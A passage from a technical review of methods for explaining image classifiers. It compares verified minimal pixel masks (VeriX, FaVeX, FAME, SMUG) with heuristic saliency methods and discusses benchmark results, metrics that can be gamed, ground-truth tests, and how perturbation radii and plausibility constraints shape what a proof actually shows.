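| 20 | digits | 0.1 | 71 (9%) | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 (34%) | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | digits | 0.2 | 83 (11%) | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 (28%) | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2/255 | 204 (20%) | 468 | 198 | 14 |

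The digit images are 28 by 28 pixels and the colour images are 32 by 32. The paper doesn't give the total number of features in a colour image. It calls the kept features pixels, so the shares assume a total of 1,024. The shares would be a third as large if the paper counted each pixel's three colour values separately.

The first two methods are the loops of VeriX and VeriX+. All three methods used the same verifier, so the differences in time come only from the search strategies. The three methods returned masks of the same average size, as expected if the verifier settles nearly every query. At this scale, computing a minimal or nearly minimal mask takes less than a minute. Larger networks did not always have larger masks. On traffic signs, the network with 100 ReLUs had smaller masks than the one with 20, at twice the radius.

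The other two networks are convolutional, with about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs. Both were specially trained to make their robustness easier to prove. The next table compares results for the standard definition and the three-way one, which lets undecided pixels vary, on the same kind of hardware with 60 seconds per query.

| ReLUs | Images | Radius | Standard mask | Time | Three-way mask | Pixels with a counterexample | Time |
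|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | 10 digits | 0.25 | 248 (32%) | 45 min | 255 (32%) | 160 | 10 min |
| 24,600 | 10 photographs | 8/255 | 461 (45%) | 2.5 h | 462 (45%) | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | 3 digits | 0.25 | 452 (58%) | 4.0 h | 457 (58%) | 207 | 1.2 h |
| 230,000 | 3 photographs | 16/255 | 731 (71%) | 7.1 h | 733 (72%) | 467 | 1.8 h |

Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexample for any kept pixel on either network. The masks are sufficient, but seven hours of computation did not show whether any of the 731 pixels is needed. The three-way version is faster and finds counterexamples, though each one also alters pixels whose status the verifier could not determine. On the largest network, both kinds of mask cover more than half the image. The results are based on three images per dataset.

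The test radii are larger than the training radii, which were 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for photographs. The mask is empty where a network is provably robust, so the tests had to use radii beyond the range where the training helps most.

FaVeX's speed advantage over halving shrinks as networks grow. It was up to 16 times as fast on the small networks, but only about twice as fast on digits with the largest network and 1.3 times as fast on photographs. On the photographs, testing one pixel at a time took 1.9 hours and FaVeX took 1.8. Halving was slower than both because most of the pixels in these photographs stay in the mask.

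### Savings from a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues tested their abstraction method, which merges similar neurons, against plain deletion on three networks:

- a digit network with seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units, which are smooth, S-shaped alternatives to ReLUs;
- a ReLU network for CIFAR-10 with two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers;
- a sigmoid network for 43 kinds of traffic sign, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, which classified 84.8% of signs correctly.

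The full times below are averages over 100 images. The last two columns give the average mask size when the computation stopped at a time limit. Here the paper does count whole pixels.

| Images | Radius | Full time, standard | Full time, abstraction | Limit | Mask at limit, standard | Mask at limit, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 (52%) | 204 (26%) |
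| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 31 min | 20 min | 1,000 s | 449 (44%) | 308 (30%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 10,000 s | 502 (49%) | 231 (23%) |

The time saving of 36% to 56% is useful, but it does not let exact methods handle networks of a larger scale. The gain is more striking under a time limit, where the mask is often half the size. Most of that gain comes from fast early queries. For traffic signs, a query took 1.9 seconds on a network cut to 10% of its neurons and 15.7 seconds on one cut to 90%.

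However, the radii are very small. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the proof covers only changes too small to store in such an image.

### FAME against VeriX+

Boumazouza and colleagues ran FAME and VeriX+ on an Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. They drew 100 images from each dataset and averaged the results over the images on which the network was not robust. The radius was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The last column gives results after an added exact step, in which VeriX+ shrinks FAME's mask until it is minimal. Shares for traffic signs again assume 1,024 pixels.

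| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (36%), 13.9 s | 225 (29%), 8.8 s | 224 (29%), 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (20%), 56.7 s | 122 (16%), 5.6 s | 114 (14%), 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 (31%), 56.2 s | 333 (32%), 5.3 s | 333 (32%), 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 (33%), 185.0 s | 322 (31%), 7.4 s | 322 (31%), 138.1 s |

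FAME is 25 times as fast as VeriX+ on the convolutional sign network, and its mask is slightly smaller, even though only VeriX+ is designed to find a minimal one. This is possible because the two methods approach different minimal masks. Proving minimality requires an exact step that takes another 131 seconds on this network, which uses up most of the time saved and removes no pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues call these networks medium- to large-scale, but by the paper's description each has only 20 ReLUs, because the convolutional layers have none. The number of ReLUs is also a poor guide to the size of a mask. The fully connected digit network has the same two layers of ten ReLUs as the smallest FaVeX network, yet VeriX+ kept 36% of the image at a radius of 0.05, while FaVeX kept 9% at the larger radius of 0.1. Part of the gap may arise because FAME's averages leave out images with empty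 masks. The rest may come from training, since De Palma and colleagues trained their small networks with a penalty on large weights.

A harder test used ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. Its layer sizes imply about 6,000 ReLUs. It was trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 2/255, the same radius as in the test. On a server with an Nvidia A100 GPU, VeriX+ with its exact verifier consistently ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished on every image.

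The resulting masks are large. Over 100 images, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving a mask that covers 53% of the image. For the complete procedure, with its final pixel-by-pixel check, the paper reports only 241 freed pixels, or a mask of 76%. The check can only free more pixels, so the two averages cannot come from the same runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

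### Deeper networks without pixel masks

The neuron-activation method that Kolárik and colleagues published in September 2026 is designed for deeper networks rather than larger images. They trained fully connected networks with up to 14 layers of 50 ReLUs on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and computed explanations for 100 images from each dataset. They used a computer with a 64-thread AMD processor and 256 GB of memory, and limited each explanation to 15 minutes for traffic signs and 10 minutes for the other two datasets.

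An earlier method of the same kind, which encodes the whole network directly, timed out on every image once the networks had four layers. The version that fixes every ReLU was fastest on traffic signs. On digits and CIFAR-10, it timed out on some of the deeper networks, where a hybrid that leaves a few selected ReLUs free did better. VeriX was much slower on all three image datasets. With 200 ReLUs per layer, VeriX failed in most image tests, and several of the new variants also timed out.

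These results extend exact methods to deeper networks, though a network with 14 layers of 50 ReLUs has only 700, far fewer than FaVeX's convolutional networks. The output is a logical condition instead of a mask, and it can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a VeriX mask. Speed depends partly on how much the condition covers beyond the original image. The fastest setting usually returned a condition that covered only that image, so Kolárik and colleagues used the second fastest for their comparisons.

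### A solver on the first layer only

A much older method did run a solver on a full-size image network, by leaving most of the network out of the problem. Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, first tried to encode a whole digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. The solver found a minimum mask for 41 of 100 images and gave up on the other 59. Their alternative, SMUG, has three steps:

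1. Run the classifier on the original image and score each neuron of the first layer by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight path from all-zero activations to the actual ones.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest positive scores.
3. Find the smallest mask that keeps these neurons active when black replaces the hidden pixels.

If W and b are the weights and constants of the first layer, the third step is

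minimise the sum of all m_i subject to (W(m⊙x) + b)_t > γ·(Wx + b)_t for every selected neuron t

with each m_i either 0 or 1. The number γ sets how much of its original activation a neuron must retain. The constraints are linear in the mask, and the problem is the same size however many layers follow the first.

Sahoo and colleagues applied SMUG to Inception-v1, a network that sorts 224-by-224-pixel photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They selected 3,000 neurons, set γ to 0 and gave each 4-by-4-pixel block one mask variable, for a total of 3,136. Across 3,304 images, the masks covered an average of 17% of the photograph.

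The solver's answer is exact only for the first layer. The program does not require the classifier to give the masked image the same label, and the three-pixel example shows how the label can change. Suppose one neuron is pixel 3 and another is ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). On the white image, the second neuron outputs 0, so its score is 0 and SMUG selects only the first. The smallest mask that keeps that neuron active is {3}, and with the other two pixels black, the decision changes to "no".

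Sahoo and colleagues left the constraint out on purpose, because they consider a classifier's output on masked images unreliable. They instead cropped each photograph to a box around the mask and scored the crop by its size and the classifier's confidence. Lower scores are better. SMUG's median score was −1.26, compared with −1.23 for keeping every pixel that feeds into a selected neuron, without a solver, and −1.10 for Grad-CAM. The solver removed about two thirds of the pixels but barely changed the score, so SMUG's lead over Grad-CAM comes mostly from the choice of neurons.

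### The distance to current vision models

How hard a network is to verify depends mainly on how many of its units can switch between on and off, as De Palma and colleagues point out. The standard ResNet50 design, which dates from 2015, has about 9.6 million such units (ReLUs) for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, some 40 times as many as the largest FaVeX network. The FaVeX network seems closer to practical size when measured by weights, with 17 million to ResNet50's roughly 25 million.

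The image is larger too. In the standard FaVeX test on photographs, the computation took an average of 25 seconds per pixel. At that rate, a mask for a photograph with 50,176 pixels would take about two weeks, even if the network were no harder to verify. Dividing the photograph into 50 regions would reduce the loop to 50 queries, but each query would free about a thousand pixels at once, and the main obstacle is settling even one such query on a network of this size.

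Newer vision models are even further beyond the reach of exact methods. In 2026, Gu and colleagues applied their heuristic search to a model with seven billion weights, about 400 times as many as the largest FaVeX network. Such models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations by one another. This means the models are not piecewise linear, so the exact encoding of ReLU networks does not cover them. De Palma and colleagues think verifiers must improve before proven masks can be extended to other network designs at scale.

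Supporters of exact masks, including Bassan and colleagues, argue that verifiers keep getting better and that every mask algorithm benefits when they do. The record partly supports this. On the sign network with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX cut the time from eight minutes to 30 seconds without changing the mask. Developers also test their verifiers against each other in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, whose benchmarks include ResNet-2B and two of the networks Bassan and colleagues used. De Palma and colleagues report that the leading entries combine branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics cards.

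However, FaVeX already uses a verifier of this type, so its long running times are not due to an outdated solver. The large speedups have come on networks with at most 100 ReLUs, where finding a minimal mask was already feasible. On larger networks, progress has mostly meant finding sufficient masks that cover half the image or more. A faster verifier will raise these limits, but there is no evidence in the measurements that it will soon handle 40 times as many ReLUs and 49 times as many pixels at once.

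Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, and experiments by Salman and colleagues showed how much this tightens the bounds. This may be the most realistic way to get exact masks for a new safety-critical classifier on small images. Even there it has limits, since the largest FaVeX network was trained this way and the verifier still left about 250 pixels per image undecided at the radii tested.

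## How often heuristic masks are wrong

Heuristic masks are usually the only kind available for networks too large for a verifier. How often they are wrong depends heavily on what counts as an error. Most fail the verifier's standard, but the heuristics were designed to meet weaker standards, and researchers have less evidence about how often they miss those.

### Anchors and SIS under a verifier

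Bassan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, their 2025 paper on merging neurons. They used two popular heuristics to compute masks for 100 images from each of three datasets, and measured how many masks were robustly sufficient. The perturbation radius was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, adds image segments to a mask until the decision has a high probability, typically 95%, of staying the same when the rest of the image is randomly replaced. It estimates that probability from samples. SIS ("sufficient input subsets") starts with the full image and hides one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the score least, until every pixel is hidden. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the score passes a threshold.

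The table gives the share of sufficient masks and the average time per image. For comparison, the last two rows repeat the earlier times of the methods that use a verifier.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Plain deletion | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 31 min | 100%, 6.5 h |
| Deletion with merged neurons | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 20 min | 100%, 2.8 h |

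Anchors is hundreds of times faster than the proof-based methods, but SIS took longer than both of them on digits. Its backward pass hides the 784 pixels one by one and tries every remaining pixel at each step, which takes 307,720 classifier runs.

The test checks for sufficiency against every perturbation, which neither heuristic is designed to guarantee. Anchors aims for probabilistic sufficiency and SIS for baseline sufficiency. In the three-pixel example, a method with a threshold of 70%, or one that fills the other pixels with mid-grey, would be right by its own definition to return {3}, but a verifier that allows every value from 0 to 1 would reject that mask.

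The reply is fair, but the failures are not harmless. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is less than three brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. When a mask actually fails at that radius, an almost invisible change to the hidden pixels flips the decision.

The percentages also don't clearly show how well the heuristics choose pixels. The verifier's bounds may be loose, so a mask that it can't prove sufficient may still be sufficient. When the network is robust on an image even with every pixel free, any mask passes, which may account for some of Anchors' 25%. Larger masks also pass more easily, and the comparison doesn't list the sizes of the heuristic masks. Random masks of the same size would have been a useful control.

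Bassan and colleagues also measured how much of each traffic-sign mask lay inside the region that people had marked as the sign. The share was 93% for their proven masks and 60% for Anchors, which is some evidence that the proven masks are better focused. However, the photographs are cropped closely around the signs, so even a random mask would score well above zero.

### Edges that are not in the image

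A heuristic mask can also pass the usual check and still be wrong, because the classifier may be responding to a pattern that the mask created. Suppose a photograph contains a plain white strip four pixels long, and black replaces hidden pixels. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the strip into stripes. If the classifier associates stripes with fences, it may give the masked image a high "fence" score, although the photograph had no stripes.

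Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, define explanation artefacts as artificial edges of this kind. They measure them by a hallucination score:

hallucination score = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

For one photograph of a barn, a pixel mask optimised without any smoothness constraint produced the outline of a second barn that was not in the photograph. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues avoid this, but they are too coarse to separate a fine pattern from its surroundings. For example, a smooth mask for a harp also includes the child playing it.

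Kolek and colleagues' alternative, ShearletX, doesn't mask pixels at all. It first writes the image as a weighted sum of shearlets, which are small, elongated wave patterns of many sizes, positions and orientations. The mask then multiplies each weight by a number from 0 to 1, and the method turns the result back into an image. The search maximises

E[class probability] − λ1·(sum of the mask values) − λ2·(total brightness of the masked image)

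where the expectation is over random noise in place of the removed weights. The last term deletes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need.

A theorem about edges motivates the use of shearlets. In an idealised image with unlimited resolution, the weights of shearlets aligned with an edge shrink only slowly as the shearlets get finer, while the weights everywhere else shrink very fast. Masking multiplies the weights by numbers between 0 and 1, which can make them shrink faster but never more slowly, so the masked image cannot have an edge where the original had none. Real images have finite resolution, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

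Kolek and colleagues measured the hallucination scores of masks on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 network. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high scores, and smooth masks had scores very close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks. It also retained more of the class probability than smooth masks did, relative to the amount of image information kept. Its main drawback is that it is five times slower to compute than smooth masks.

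The hallucination score counts new edges without testing whether the classifier responds to them. A sharp binary mask over a plain background always creates edges along its outline, including when it is a minimum mask from a solver that assumes black replacement. A high score therefore means that a mask may be misleading, but the share of masks with high scores is not an error rate. The score also misses artefacts without edges, such as a false colour or a smooth gradient.

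### Masks that justify the wrong label

A more direct test is to use the same method to compute a mask for a label the classifier rejected. If it succeeds, its masks for the correct label are less convincing. One of the CIFAR-10 examples in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* is a photograph of a bird. The network gives "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001, yet a mask optimised for "frog" had an insertion score of 0.71, even with a smoothness penalty.

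The 2022 paper borrows two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can prove no false ones. Here the statements are of the form "the classifier sees label a in this image", and the classifier's own probability f(a) serves as the degree of truth. The method produces a map for every label, and g(a) is the insertion score of that map, with grey in place of hidden pixels. Leaving out some thresholds for very small probabilities, the definitions are

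completeness = g(a)/f(a), or 1 if that is smaller

soundness = f(a)/g(a), or 1 if that is smaller

and the image receives the lowest value over all labels for each. A method does well on both only if g(a) follows f(a) closely.

In the paper's example, the network assigns a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak smoothness penalty, the masks for these labels had insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29. The evidence for "desk" was complete, but the score for "desktop computer" was more than twice the network's probability for that label, so soundness was only about 0.4. With a penalty ten times as strong, the insertion scores were 0.65 and 0.15. Completeness fell slightly, to 0.97, and soundness rose to about 0.9.

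As with the linear classifier mentioned earlier, a mask made of scattered pixels can support almost any label. A smoothness penalty rules out most such masks and so lowers g(a) for all labels, which reduces completeness and raises soundness. For the correct label, g(a) falls only slightly, because the pixels of a real object tend to lie together, while chance evidence for a wrong label is usually scattered. Computing the mask at low resolution and enlarging it has the same effect.

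The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 network. High values are better except for deletion.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's mask, strong smoothing, low resolution | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same with weak smoothing | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| The same at full resolution | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
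| Blur mask of Fong and Vedaldi (2017) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Mask network of Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random numbers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Round blob in the centre | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Weak smoothing is better on both insertion and deletion, so anyone who looked only at those two measures would choose it. Soundness is the only measure here that clearly favours the stronger penalty. The blur mask of 2017 was less sound than random numbers, which is less surprising given that random numbers aren't chosen to support any label.

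Phang and colleagues' method has high soundness because its network computes a mask for the most likely label and returns the same mask for every other label, so it never computes a mask to support a wrong one. When the paper's own method did the same, its soundness also rose, with no loss of completeness. Measuring completeness on the less likely labels alone reveals this shortcut, because both versions do badly there. The paper recommends the two measures as a sanity check and warns against treating them as proof that a method is safe to deploy.

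### Scores that a method can game

The last row of the table is a reason to doubt rankings of methods by insertion score. A round blob in the centre of every image ties with the paper's recommended mask on insertion, even though the blob depends on neither the photograph nor the classifier. It scores this well because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

A method can also reach a high insertion score by optimising it directly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* does this with an optimiser called EQO, which adjusts five nested masks, covering from 10% to 90% of the image, to maximise the score each gives. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 network, EQO's insertion score was 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, 0.516 for the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues, and 0.480 for RISE. But EQO's maps were fragmented and noisy, and its deletion score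 was the worst of all the methods.

The paper then gave the same optimiser an all-black image and a target class. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so only the mask's pattern could lead a network to report the target. Each network reported the target class in 93% to 100% of cases.

Another test examined whether the revealed pixels worked through the same internal features as the original image. The paper identified the channels of a late layer that supported the original decision, switched them off, and measured the insertion score again. On ResNet50, 82% of the score remained with EQO's maps, compared with 38% for RISE and 41% for extremal perturbations. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing. EQO's masks thus led the network to the same answer through different features from those it had used for the full photograph.

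These results weaken the case for the insertion score but are fairly reassuring about the older heuristics, which showed the fault much less. The paper also proposes a repair that blocks, at each step, any part of the gradient that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version cut the success rate on black images to about 0.1%, and its insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.590, still ahead of the existing methods. It took 1.6 seconds per map, compared with 6.3 for RISE and 33.5 for extremal perturbations. The internal test is less conclusive on transformers, where it did not separate EQO from two ordinary methods.

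The same concern applies to other heuristics that optimise something close to the scores used to judge them. Møller and colleagues evaluate their insertion optimiser by insertion minus deletion, though with two different replacement rules, because earlier work had found the curves sensitive to such settings. The greedy searches of Chen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues choose among about 50 whole regions, so they can form far fewer patterns than a method that sets each pixel of the mask freely. None of these papers includes the black-image test for these heuristics.

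Other yardsticks have similar weaknesses. The box score by which Sahoo and colleagues judged SMUG, their first-layer solver method, is a popular localisation measure from Dabkowski and Gal:

log(max(0.05, a)) − log(c)

where a is the box's share of the image and c is the classifier's confidence in the correct label for the crop, enlarged to full size. SMUG's median was −1.26, and lower is better. Sahoo and colleagues then ignored explanations altogether and searched a coarse 10-by-10 grid for the box with the best score. Its median was −2.27. The boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored only about −0.3, worse than a fixed box in the centre of the image, at −0.64.

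To show that the best-scoring box can be a false explanation, Sahoo and colleagues put a large cat and a small copy of it side by side on a white background. The classifier's confidence in the correct label was 0.84 with both cats, 0.83 with the large one alone and 0.15 with the small one alone. The classifier clearly relied on the large cat, which SMUG's mask marked. The box search chose the small one, because cropping and enlarging it gives a confident answer from a smaller area. They deserve credit for publishing this, since the same measure was their main evidence that SMUG works.

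When measures are weak, researchers often report several, but this helps only if the measures agree. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests rank the same methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that scored better than leading methods on existing measures.

### Tests with a known answer

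The best way to check whether a map is wrong is to compare it with an explanation already known to be right. Nobody has such an explanation for ordinary photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that the right explanation depends on what the network learned, which may be a shortcut in the background.

One solution is to build images in which only one feature can affect the classification. The same paper uses circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, pasted onto crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Colour, size, angle and position are random, and the test images have different backgrounds from the training images. This leaves the classifier little to use except the shape, so the shape is taken as the correct map. The assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a single corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth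 Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a related dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings, where particular parts determine the class. Researchers can change a part and see directly whether the decision depends on it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a cause in real photographs instead. They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was no help in telling cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

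The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. These networks scored 0.92 on data with the same bias but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 in both cases. A good attribution map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second.

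Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each attribution map, they divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of the network's training data. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been useful or irrelevant in training explained only 2% to 3%.

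The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector that has no access to the network. Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for the new networks, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

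Some maps that marked an irrelevant watermark may have been right about their classifier. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures carried one. The unfamiliar watermark evidently affected their scores, so a map that gives it some importance may be correct. The stronger evidence of error is that the maps treated the first two groups almost identically, although the behaviour of those groups clearly differed.

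The five methods work from gradients or pass relevance back through the network's layers, and none hides parts of the image. Occlusion or RISE would measure how the score changes when the watermark is hidden, so they should be better able to tell the two groups apart. Clark and colleagues did not test either method, so their percentages are not an error rate for masks.

How well a map performs also depends on the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on classifiers that detect AI-generated images, but limits the conclusion to that task. It notes that several attribution methods beat a random baseline in a controlled comparison on ordinary object classification.

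## Whether the proved property is the one people want

Many heuristic masks fail a verifier's test, but that matters only if the test checks what people want to know. A proof covers exactly the images its definition permits. A misleading mask can pass if the definition permits too few images, and a useful mask can fail if it permits too many.

### What the radius decides

The three-pixel image shows how much the result depends on the perturbation radius ε. The score is x3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 0.5, and all three pixels are white. The table gives the lowest score that the permitted changes can produce for each of three masks.

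| Radius | No pixel kept | {3} kept | {1, 3} kept | Minimal masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the empty mask |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | {3} |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

The answer changes at radii of 0.5 and 0.75, although the classifier and the image stay the same. Each mask is correct for its radius. But at 0.4 the proved answer is "none", which is not what people want when they ask which pixels made the classifier answer "yes".

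Proofs for larger images use small radii because a wider range leaves more ReLUs undecided and loosens the verifier's bounds. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues describe limiting the range as more feasible than letting hidden pixels take any value. The mask also grows with the radius. De Palma and colleagues show a handwritten digit whose mask, for their network with 230,000 ReLUs at ε = 0.25, they call too large to be meaningful. Only the pixels for which the verifier had found a counterexample pointed to a recognisable change into another digit.

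If the radius is too small, however, the mask is empty, so researchers look for a radius between these extremes for each network. For CIFAR-10 alone, the radii in the tests described earlier differed by a factor of about 60, so the properties proved for those masks also differ.

At a radius of 0.01, the classifier still receives almost all the information in the "hidden" pixels outside the mask. The proof shows only that slight noise in those pixels cannot change the decision, whereas people usually take a mask to mean that the classifier recognised the object from the pixels inside it.

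A linear classifier with two pixels shows how the two readings differ. Its score is 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1, which equals 1 when pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black. At ε = 0.3, either pixel alone can lower the score by 0.6, and both together can lower it by 1.2, to below zero. The minimal masks are therefore {1} and {2}, with no basis for preferring either. With black replacement, hiding pixel 2 changes nothing and hiding pixel 1 lowers the score to −1, so the only minimal mask is {1}. Under slight noise, a pixel's importance depends on how sensitive the score is to it, not on its brightness. This is one reason why proved masks for digits include so much black background.

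The noise property is exactly what someone wants if they worry about sensor noise or small deliberate attacks on a traffic-sign camera, but it is nearly irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know whether the classifier used the lesion.

### Fillings that no camera would record

Raising the radius to 1 does not solve the doctor's problem, because the pixels outside the mask can then take any values. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that tells images of "0" from images of "1". A mask is sufficient for a "0" only if the classifier still outputs "0" whatever the rest of the image shows, including parts of other digits or a cat. If one such filling produces a "1", the mask fails, even if it works for every real image of a 0 or a 1.

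Their remedy is a detector π that outputs 1 for realistic images and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient if

π(m(S, z)) = 1 implies c(m(S, z)) = c(x), for every image z

where m(S, z) has the pixels of the original image x inside S and those of z elsewhere. Keeping more pixels still narrows the range of images to cover, so the deletion algorithm works as before.

The detector can make the problem much harder. Amir and colleagues prove that the complexity of explaining a classifier together with a detector is dominated by that of explaining the detector. One can find a minimal mask for a decision tree in polynomial time, but in their example the task becomes NP-hard when a more expressive model, such as a neural network, is used to recognise realistic images.

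For a ReLU classifier with a ReLU detector, checking a mask stays in coNP, since one image that the detector accepts and the classifier assigns to a different class is enough to refute the mask. One can also merge the two into a single network. The practical difficulty is that recognising realistic photographs may take a large generative network, which is often harder to build than the classifier, and the verifier would have to handle both.

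The guarantee also depends on the detector, because the proof doesn't cover realistic images that the detector wrongly rejects. Restricting the fillings removes unnecessary pixels from masks, but even with a perfect detector it can let in pixels that are merely correlated with the ones that matter. Suppose the three-pixel image had a fourth pixel that the classifier ignores but that always has the same brightness as pixel 3 in real images. Keeping pixel 4 white then forces pixel 3 to be white too, so {1, 4} is a proved minimal mask at ε = 1. A reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses pixel 4.

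The example now has four minimal masks instead of two. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can also increase the number of redundant explanations. They filter explanations by coverage, the set of inputs each one explains. Here {1, 3} and {1, 4} cover the same real images, so comparing their coverage can reveal that they are duplicates but can't show which pixel the classifier uses.

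Constraints are easier to write down for tables of data than for photographs. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract if-then rules from a dataset and restrict the solver to inputs that obey them. In census data, everyone listed as a husband is married, so an explanation that includes "husband" can leave out marital status. They also found that LIME, SHAP and Anchors can look considerably more accurate once impossible combinations no longer count as counterexamples. Some of the errors that verifiers find in heuristic explanations may therefore rest on inputs that never occur. But they worked with decision lists, boosted trees and binarised neural networks, and nobody has a list of short rules that describes realistic photographs.

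Chockler and colleagues deny that images have this problem. They argue that a partly covered photograph is still a valid photograph, because an object in front of a cat's ear does not alter the visible pixels of its eye. One of their test sets consists of ImageNet photographs with random patches of colour over them. They accept that the argument fails for tabular data, where features constrain each other.

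The argument is reasonable for a photograph with one covered region. It is weaker for a mask that keeps 3% of the image on a plain canvas, which doesn't look like anything a camera would record, and it doesn't apply to the noise patterns that a verifier searches. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* changes the classifier instead of the definition. Bassan and colleagues train a network to output its own mask and also train it on masked images, so these are no longer unfamiliar to it. This can't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

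### One proved mask among many

The mask that the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order of pixels, so a proved minimal mask may be one of many. Boumazouza and colleagues consider the most concise explanations the most useful, but the minimal masks can all be the same size. The earlier network answers "yes" as long as at least one pixel of every listed pair stays white. With 20 pairs that have no pixel in common, it has 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576, minimal masks at ε = 1. Each mask contains 20 pixels and shares none of them with at least one other minimal mask.

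This freedom is open to abuse. Suppose a classifier for chest X-rays can reach its decision from either the lungs or a hospital's stamp in the corner. A developer who would rather not show the stamp can have the algorithm test its pixels first. The lungs are enough for the decision, so the algorithm drops the stamp and returns a mask of the lungs with a valid proof.

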